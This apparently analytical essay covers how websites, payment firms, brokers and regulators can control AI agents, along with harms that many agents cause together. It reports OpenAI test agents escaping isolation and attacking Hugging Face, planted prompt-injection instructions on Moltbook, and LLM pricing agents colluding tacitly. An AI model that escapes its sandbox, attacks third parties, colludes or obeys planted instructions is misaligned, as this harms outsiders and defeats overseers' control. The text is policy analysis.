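A website's operator can see every request an agent sends to the site and can block an address, require a login, slow down a busy visitor or close an account. The operator can also see what an agent publishes or changes on the site, whichever model the agent uses. It cannot see what the agent does on other sites, so if an agent collects complaints on one site and uses them to harass people on another, neither operator can see both activities.

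The mildest control is robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the automated visitors it does not want. In August 2025, Amazon used this file to tell bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away, but the file is only advisory, as PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes. Stronger controls require the site to recognise the agent, but many agents look like ordinary browsers.

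| Intermediary | What it sees | What it can refuse | Where its view ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Goals, tool results and requested actions | Single requests or the whole account | Other providers' models, and open-weight models run at home |
| Cloud host | The paying customer, computing use and network addresses | The machine | Encrypted content and home computers |
| Payment company | Seller, amount and time | Any payment above a cap | Invoices, some cryptocurrency and agents that never pay |
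| Website | Requests and actions on its own pages | Visits, logins and accounts | Other sites, and agents that pass for people |

### Amazon and the agent that did not identify itself

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity tested whether a website can use the law to keep out an agent that it struggles to block technically. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon in the user's account.

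In about late 2024, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents on its site. Perplexity agreed, then started again with its Comet browser, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves (IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*). A browser normally identifies itself with a *user-agent string*, a short label that it sends with each request. Perplexity declined to use one that would let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

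Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued on November 4, 2025. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A company that sues under it must also show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year.

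On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. It barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected. Chesney found that the users had given permission but Amazon had not, and that the users' permission was not enough. She drew on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision under which a platform could withdraw another company's access regardless of what the platform's users wanted. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17.

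### The ruling of August 4

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. Its decision depended on the meaning of "access" and on what the computers involved send to one another. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) summarizes the court's description of the software. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as to click a button. The user's browser then carries out the instruction, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

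The court concluded from this that Perplexity itself had not entered Amazon's computers. It also decided that Perplexity had not done so through the Assistant. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person who accesses Amazon is the user, with the tool's help. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

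This distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, in which the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The court also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading of the law, ordinary shoppers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

The distinction is fairly thin, since Perplexity's servers chose the clicks. Still, someone who directs a friend through a shop by telephone has not entered the shop, though they may share the blame for what the friend breaks. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

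The result could differ for other software. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that a company might be the one gaining access if its servers contacted the website directly or if it had more control over its agent. The court also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. The judges were not convinced by Amazon's security concerns or by its argument that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer.

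On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, warning of "potentially destructive AI agents" in secure systems. The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling concerned only the injunction, so the lawsuit continues. The trial is set for September 27, 2027 (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026).

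Amazon has since relied more on contracts and technical blocks. On September 20, it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the stores where Muse could shop. Users saw a message that an unauthorised agent had breached Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could not see passwords. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon proves this, the question of access could be reopened, because the ruling depended on what those servers did.

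### What the ruling means for someone with 40 agents

The ruling helps Perplexity, but it is less clear that it helps the trader. If the user is the one who accesses a website, then the trader accesses Amazon when her agents log in. In a comment on a post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against users. The judges' worry about criminalising shoppers suggests that they would resist a hacking claim, but they did not rule one out.

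Breach of contract is a more realistic risk. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn, which had tried to use the hacking law to stop it from collecting public profiles. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. Those damages are a hundred times what the trader's company has. Amazon would probably close her account instead of suing, which could hurt her more than a lawsuit if she also sells there. She runs less risk if her 16 price agents read only public pages without logging in.

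It may also matter who runs the agents. If her freelance technician runs them on his own server, that server contacts Amazon directly, as in *Power Ventures*. He might then count as the person who gains access, even though he is a sole trader, far smaller than Perplexity.

The ruling also weakens the case for control through intermediaries. Amazon wanted to stop all of an agent provider's users by stopping the provider. On these facts, it can't do that under the hacking law, and enforcing the terms of service means dealing with users one account at a time, so Amazon again faces the problem of many small operators.

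The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to keep their own systems from connecting directly to the websites their agents use. This legally safer design may make the agents harder to detect, because they reach a website from thousands of home connections instead of from company servers, whose addresses website operators can learn to recognise.

Website operators can still lawfully block software, and the Muse case shows that this can work against an agent that does not identify itself. But thousands of people started using Muse at once, which gave operators plenty of similar traffic to study, and a single home-made agent is harder to detect.

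### How stockbrokers check automated orders

For 15 years, American stock markets have relied on intermediaries to control automated customers. Only certain firms, mostly brokers, can send orders directly to an exchange. Some brokers used to let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's name without any checks, a practice traders called "naked access". The research firm Aite Group estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading in 2009.

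The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with the market access rule, adopted in 2010 and in force from 2011. The broker's system must reject an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds the customer's credit limit or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year. The SEC does not need to know every customer's trading program, because every order passes through a firm that it already supervises.

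Some of the main penalties in the rule's early years were:

| Year | Broker | What went wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Knight Capital | A faulty update sent out millions of unintended orders | $12 million |
| 2014 | Wedbush | Customers could change some of their own risk settings | $2.44 million |
| 2014 | Morgan Stanley | Staff raised a customer's limit without adequate checks | $4 million |
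| 2015 | Goldman Sachs | About 16,000 mispriced options orders reached the market | $7 million |
| 2016 | Merrill Lynch | Limits were too high to stop mistaken orders | $12.5 million |

These fines total about $38 million, which is little for firms of this size. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012, about 38 times its fine. A broker also has to cover trades that its customer can't pay for, so it has its own reasons to set sensible limits.

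The cases show how such limits fail. In 2012, an employee of Rochdale Securities, one of Morgan Stanley's customers, bought about 1.6 million Apple shares when his client had ordered 1,625. Morgan Stanley had a daily limit of $200 million for Rochdale that should have stopped him, but its staff raised it to $500 million and then to $750 million. Rochdale went out of business. Merrill Lynch allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. A spending cap on the trader's buying agents would also fail if she or her bank raised it every time an agent reached it.

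The rule made every automated order subject to somebody's limit. Accidents still happened, as at Knight a year after the rule took effect, and nobody can count how many harmful orders it prevented. The approach should also work well for payments, because software can check the amount against a limit. It works badly for emails and blog posts, which have no price or size to check and which an agent can send without going through a licensed firm.

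### Ticket bots

Ticket sellers rely on their websites' own limits, as do most companies that deal with agents. They have long fought resellers who use software to buy hundreds of seats at once. In 2007, Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, a company that supplied such software to ticket brokers. Goldman wonders how that fits with the Perplexity ruling, since the brokers seem to have run the software themselves.

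The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which Congress passed in 2016, prohibits getting around a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits, and knowingly reselling tickets obtained that way. The central ban does not mention bots, so it applies equally to a script, an AI agent and a group of people using false accounts. This is a sensible model for a law on agents because nobody has to prove what kind of software controlled an account.

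The FTC has rarely enforced the law. It brought its first three cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed, and only two more by the end of 2025. In the first three, it said that three New York brokers had used hundreds of false accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers could not pay that much, so the FTC settled for $3.7 million, or about 12%.

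In one of these, from August 2025, the FTC accused Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, of buying at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months for nearly $57 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets per buyer, the company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets, an average of fewer than six each, so no single account would have looked suspicious. Someone running agents could split purchases in the same way unless the website links accounts to verified people.

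In the other case, the FTC sued the intermediary, accusing Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, in September 2025 of knowingly letting brokers exceed the limits. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers had 6,345 accounts and 246,407 tickets, and an executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". Ticketmaster earns a fee when it first sells a ticket and another when a broker resells it on its site. The companies dispute the accusations. If the FTC is right, Ticketmaster could see much of the abuse and had a financial reason to tolerate it.

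A stockbroker loses money when a customer's program goes wrong, but a ticket site may earn more. Unless the law makes them pay for some of the harm, model providers are more like the ticket site, because they charge for harmful tasks as well as useful ones. Harmful tasks also put a provider's reputation at risk, but that matters less when the fraud is too small to make the news.

### Competitors, false alarms and privacy

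A company that can refuse dangerous agents can also refuse its competitors' agents. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested Buy For Me, a feature that buys products from other companies' websites. It also earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest headphones bypasses the adverts. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position, says that large companies often use the hacking law against newcomers.

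Amazon may be sincere about security even if the ban also helps its advertising business. Customers who give an agent their passwords take a risk, and Amazon has to deal with the complaints. But a regulator that told websites to keep out unsafe agents without defining "unsafe" would give them a respectable excuse to keep out rivals. Warner's draft bill would instead make large platforms admit registered agents on fair terms. A better rule would combine the two approaches by allowing a website to refuse an agent for published safety reasons, if it applied the same standards to its own agents and let the agent's provider appeal.

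Model providers would also make honest mistakes about lawful agents. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, and a provider's filter catches 95% of harmful tasks but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million tasks, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, so more than 99% of the flags would be false. The trader's 400 tasks a day would produce about four false alarms. If the provider checked each one before acting, she might never notice. If it closed accounts automatically, she would be out of business within a day. She would have to appeal by filling in a form, while a large company could call its account manager.

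Some agents do useful work that website owners would rather prevent. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) presents a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, warning that Amazon's reading of the hacking law would deter journalists and researchers who collect information automatically. Someone studying whether a shop charges different customers different prices cannot realistically ask the shop for permission. This is a strong argument against treating every unwelcome agent as a hacker, though it does not mean that website owners must accept unlimited traffic.

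The loss of privacy depends heavily on which intermediary does the checking. A payment company can enforce a €2,000 cap with information it already holds. A model provider that looks for fraud has to examine what people ask their agents to do, including the messages they want drafted and the illnesses they want explained. Software can do most of the reading, but employees will see some of it, and courts or police may demand the rest. Deleting records quickly would reduce the danger, but it would also destroy evidence that victims might need. If providers kept records for only 30 days, the records would be gone by the time someone discovered a fraud in the sixth week.

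## Harms that many agents cause together

*Joint harm* is damage that arises from many acts, each acceptable alone. For example, a model provider could read every request from the trader's agents and from its other customers' agents and find nothing to refuse, even while all those agents together were bringing down a website. Tracing, registration and liability are of little use against joint harm because they help a victim find whoever did something wrong, and in these cases nobody has.

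Agents can cause joint harm in at least four ways. They can use up a shared resource (*congestion*) or pass an error from one to the next until it spreads throughout the group (a *cascade*). Sellers' agents can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Agents built on the same model can make the same mistake at the same time.

### Twenty million requests an hour

Suppose 10,000 operators each have 40 agents watching a hotel booking site for cancelled rooms during a trade fair, and each agent sends 50 requests an hour. That is one request every 72 seconds, no more than an impatient person might make. Together, the agents send 20 million requests an hour (10,000 × 40 × 50), or about 5,600 a second. If the site can handle 12 million an hour, eight million fail. Programs often retry failed requests, and if each one is retried once, the site receives at least 28 million.

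Each operator accounts for 2,000 requests an hour, or 0.01% of the total, and the site would still be overloaded without any one operator. If the failure costs the site €100,000, each operator's equal share is €10, which is not worth suing for.

Courts have faced this problem before. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), an English case about a blocked right of way, one judge remarked that one wheelbarrow left on a path may inconvenience nobody, while a hundred may block it. No owner could defend himself by saying that his own barrow did no damage. By that reasoning, the site could ask a court to restrain every operator, but it would have to identify all 10,000 of them.

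Agents can also exhaust resources other than computers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising a report on multi-agent risks, gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. In a town with 50 restaurants of 20 tables each, 20 people with such assistants would take all 1,000 tables. They would eat at 20 and cancel 980, probably too late for anyone else to book.

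### Errors that spread from agent to agent

A cascade can start with a typing error, such as a reseller's agent listing €45 headphones at €4.50. The trader's price agents detect the offer, her listing agents match it, and other shops' agents match her price. If 300 shops each sell 20 pairs at a loss of €40 a pair, together they lose €240,000, although every agent except the first did what its operator wanted. Individual operators can guard against this kind of cascade. A line of ordinary code that forbids selling below cost would protect the trader and keep her agents from passing the error on.

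The chain can also feed back on itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a market with a few energy sellers and many agents buying for customers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it. The seller raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

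Someone can start a cascade on purpose. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to get other people's agents to follow instructions planted in posts. That figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed them on.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Two sellers usually break competition law if they agree to keep prices high, but usually not if they watch each other's prices and separately decide not to undercut, even though their customers may pay just as much.

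The economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether AI agents would do this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with a cheaper model. Two agents each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for the next round. The agents had no other way to communicate. The economists ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One also warned them not to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting a rival can bring in more sales.

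Two prices serve as benchmarks for the results. At the *competitive price*, neither firm could earn more by changing its price while the other firm's price stayed the same. The *monopoly price* would give the two firms the highest combined profit. If a pair of headphones cost each firm €40, the competitive price in this market would be about €59 and the monopoly price €77.

With GPT-4, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to monopoly levels. Garra found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 16 of 21 runs with the first prompt and in six of 21 with the second, and they exceeded the monopoly price in only one run. An operator could therefore raise prices unintentionally by how they word a prompt.

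Fish and colleagues also found a likely cause. The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. When the economists restarted a run from an earlier point and added a concern about price wars to an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices than it had the first time.

Their main findings also held with models newer than GPT-4, according to Garra. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a pilot in a similar market with GPT-6-Luna, which tested whether collusion lasts once it has formed. The pilot was inconclusive because even fresh agents did not price competitively by default.

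High prices do not prove collusion, however. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that AI agents in an auction with many buyers and sellers settle on the competitive price less reliably than people do. Some agents may simply be poor traders. High prices hurt customers either way, but the difference matters to an authority deciding whether to punish anyone.

Reid and colleagues also cite a study from outside the laboratory, of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software that did not use language models. Where only two or three stations competed, their margins rose by roughly 36%. The trader, by contrast, is one of hundreds of headphone sellers, so her price agents are unlikely to have this effect unless she also sells something that only one other shop stocks.

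Garra tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller with random prices worked best. The trader could write the warning herself, but an authority would have to impose the damages, and no seller has a reason to invite another competitor.

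### When every agent makes the same mistake

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day for 60 simulated days. All the agents used the same small OpenAI model. A journey takes about 20 minutes on an empty road and 100 minutes if everyone takes the same one. The average journey is shortest, at 60 minutes, when the group splits evenly.

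When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and might crowd that road. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents avoided the recommended road, apparently expecting the others to take it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did. The agents never corrected the mistake, even when the researchers extended all ten runs to 100 days.

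Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split between the roads. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the average travel time was 44 minutes for the people and 80 for the agents, because the people took the road that the agents avoided. In a real city, the people who had let agents plan their routes would have been stuck in the traffic.

The effect depends partly on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini moved in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road, and neither did the OpenAI model when the researchers turned on its reasoning. Still, nearly all the agent products in Staufer and colleagues' Index rely on three model families, so a fault in any of them could affect agents that have nothing else in common.

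One remedy is to make the agents less alike. Groups of 20 agents averaged 71 minutes when none were warned, 65 when five were warned and 95 when all 20 were warned. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) also reports that agents with private random numbers did about as well as agents choosing independently. Randomness could also help the booking site. If all 400,000 agents wake on the hour, they send 400,000 requests at once. If each waits for a random time of up to 72 seconds, the site receives about 5,600 a second, the same as the hourly average. An agent provider could add that delay for all its customers with a line of code.

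Mixing different models is less certain to help. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents competed for a limited resource, and a mixture of models overloaded it more when it was scarce. Those models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about today's agents.

### Controls that no single organisation can supply

Reid and colleagues sort the remedies by who could apply them. The trader can control her own 40 agents. A marketplace can set rules for all its sellers, for example by limiting their requests or suspending agents whose prices move together. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents involved.

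| Control | On one marketplace | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Linking agents to people | The marketplace can check its sellers | No widely trusted body issues credentials |
| Reputation records | The marketplace can keep them | No working system resists both fake identities and inflated praise |
| Spotting patterns across agents | The marketplace can compare all its sellers | Each company sees only its own part |
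| Stopping a cascade | The marketplace can pause trading | No body has brought the companies together to arrange it |

A stop across several companies also raises a legal problem. If a cloud host paused 100,000 customers because it suspected a cascade, the customers whose orders failed might sue it. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection a company would have.

Testing has a similar gap. A fault like the one on the two roads does not show up when a developer tests one agent alone. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued in a 2025 essay that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests, but these require rival companies to agree to take part.

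Voluntary restraint is unlikely to fill these gaps. In Bariach and Law's *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), an essay in Noema magazine, 100 fishing boats receive a radio warning that whales are near. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. The ten return with a catch while the others have nothing, and Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. The booking site has the same problem. If 9,000 operators halve their requests to reduce the load on it, the other 1,000 have a better chance of getting the rooms.

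Bariach and Law use the term *unruly swarms* for populations of agents whose interactions remain unpredictable even when each agent is well behaved. They argue that well-behaved agents can still behave badly as a group, and the road experiment supports them, since every agent was only trying to shorten its own journey. They go too far in saying that agents act where there are no fines or reputations. That is true of the agents themselves, but many of their operators can be fined and have reputations to lose. The description fits anonymous operators much better than it fits the trader.

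### Whether a swarm can be responsible as a group

If no individual is to blame for a joint harm, perhaps the group is. The philosopher Christian List, interviewed in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), says that to count as an agent in its own right, a group must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd flowing through a public square does not, even if it moves in patterns that nobody in it intended.

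The 400,000 agents on the booking site are like the crowd. Their 10,000 operators want rooms for themselves, and the group has no goal of its own. The trader's 40 agents come closer to being a group agent, because they share records and all work for one shop. But the law can already hold the trader responsible.

List compares AI to companies because both can cause harm that nobody can trace to a particular person's action, which leaves a *responsibility gap*. The law narrows this gap for companies by making the company itself pay, even if no employee or director is personally liable. List points out that a court can take a company's assets, and asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. A swarm usually owns nothing. Lawmakers could give it assets through the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, but each A-corp would need a human owner, and 10,000 strangers whose agents happen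 to visit the same site would not set one up together.

Group responsibility suits organised swarms, which are also the most likely to have a single operator. It therefore does little to address the joint harms for which it is most needed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented swarm of this kind belonged to OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, using separate environments that were supposed to be isolated. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of the agents made contact with one another. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, apparently to do better in the test. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

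The agents succeeded without a leader. *AI: the swarm is here* (Baronchelli, 2026) attributes their success to a shared message board, where each agent's discoveries were available to all the others. This swarm fits List's conditions for a group agent much better than the crowd on the booking site does, because it had shared information and something like a common goal, and it acted on the outside world.

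On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless sued the company rather than the swarm, filing a civil complaint against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on *public nuisance*, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry, in a part of the complaint that Smalley (2026) quotes at length in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other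 incidents*.

OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In August, it had said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. The reply may be true, but other companies' failures would not show that OpenAI took enough care.

The state wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, two defendants would owe $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 attacking agents, they would owe $3.5 million. Both sums are small for OpenAI, though a court could count violations in other ways. The state also wants orders that would change how the company tests its agents, and that request probably matters more.

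The break-in shows that agents can act together in ways their operator did not intend. It is much weaker evidence about small operators, because a single operator with records, money and a known address ran all the agents. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli contrasts this "one population with one owner" with agents that belong to many different people. He asks whether someone harmed by those agents acting together can reach anybody with the authority to put it right.

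### Caps on each person

The simplest collective limit is a cap on how many agents one person may run. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants large swarms outlawed because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. Such a cap would have stopped OpenAI's test, but it would also stop useful work, such as that of the roughly 10,000 agents that Davenport says OpenAI used on a mathematical problem. With a cap of fewer than ten, the trader would have to give up at least 31 of her 40 agents, including price agents that only read web pages.

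A cap on agents also requires a way to count them, and operators can respond by making each agent work faster. The booking site would do better to cap requests, but that works only if people cannot easily open more accounts.

| Rule for the 10,000 operators | Requests per hour |
|---|---|
| No cap | 20 million |
| 20 agents each | 10 million |
| 20 agents each, working twice as fast | 20 million |
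| 500 requests per account | 5 million |
| 500 requests per account, with four accounts each | 20 million |

Even if everyone obeys a per-person cap, the total can grow because the cap does not limit the number of people. arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, limited each submitter to two papers a month, and total submissions still rose.

Suppose a server with such a limit receives 40,000 papers one month and 42,000 the next. Nobody has to break the rule, since 21,000 people submitting two papers each would account for all 42,000. Co-authors can also take turns as the submitter, so a group of five could post ten papers a month. The limit still prevents one person from submitting fifty papers, and it may have reduced arXiv's total.

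### Fees for each action

A fee works better than a cap where identities are easy to fake, because an operator who splits 2,000 requests among four accounts pays the same total. If the booking site charged a tenth of a cent per request, someone looking at 30 pages would pay three cents. An operator with 40 agents would pay €2 an hour, or €48 a day, nearly as much as the trader's daily bill for running 40 agents on Kimi. Most operators would probably check for rooms less often. If they didn't, the site would earn €20,000 an hour and could buy more servers.

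People would dislike paying to look at a website, and some would switch to competitors. The site could charge only when close to overload, or give everyone 100 free requests a day, but a free allowance would again reward people for opening extra accounts. Fees also favour those who expect to make the most money. A reseller who hopes to earn €50 on a room will pay more to find one than someone who needs a bed for the night.

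Deposits would suit the restaurants. If each one charged €5 per booking and refunded guests who turned up, a diner who reserved a table at all 50 and went to one would lose €245.

Fees do much less to prevent the other joint harms. A fee of a tenth of a cent would not deter a seller's agent from matching a rival's high price, or an agent from repeating an error it treated as fact.

### Emergency stops

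Stock exchanges have the most experience with stopping automated systems that drive one another to extremes. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion.

US regulators described the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by how much others were trading and ignored the price. Fast-trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased trading, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds,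 after which prices stopped falling and began to recover.

In 2015, US authorities charged a small operator, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with using software to place large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The authorities took five years to charge him, whereas the trading pause took effect without anyone knowing who he was.

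Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for any major share whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. Price bands replaced this rule from 2013. If a share is stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Regulators also tightened an older market-wide rule, so a 7% fall in the main index now stops all trading for 15 minutes. These halts respond to the combined effect of all orders, whereas brokers' limits apply to each customer's orders.

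The halts have drawbacks. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some of the pauses made matters worse, because traders could not work out what a fund was worth while the shares in it were not trading. Traders may also rush to sell if they expect a halt.

Trading halts work on an exchange because every order passes through a central place and a number shows when something is wrong. AI agents mostly lack both. The booking site has them on a small scale, since it can measure its load and put visitors in a queue when the load gets too high. When pricing errors cascade across 300 shops, there is no central place to stop them and no number that shows the problem. Slow, steady price increases would not set off an alarm.

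Model providers could stop some shared faults. Gilbert + Tobin's summary mentions "kill switches" and staggering updates so that agents do not all change at once. If a provider gave a new version to 1% of the 400,000 agents first, a fault would affect 4,000 of them, and the provider could withdraw the version before the rest received it. A provider can't do this with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
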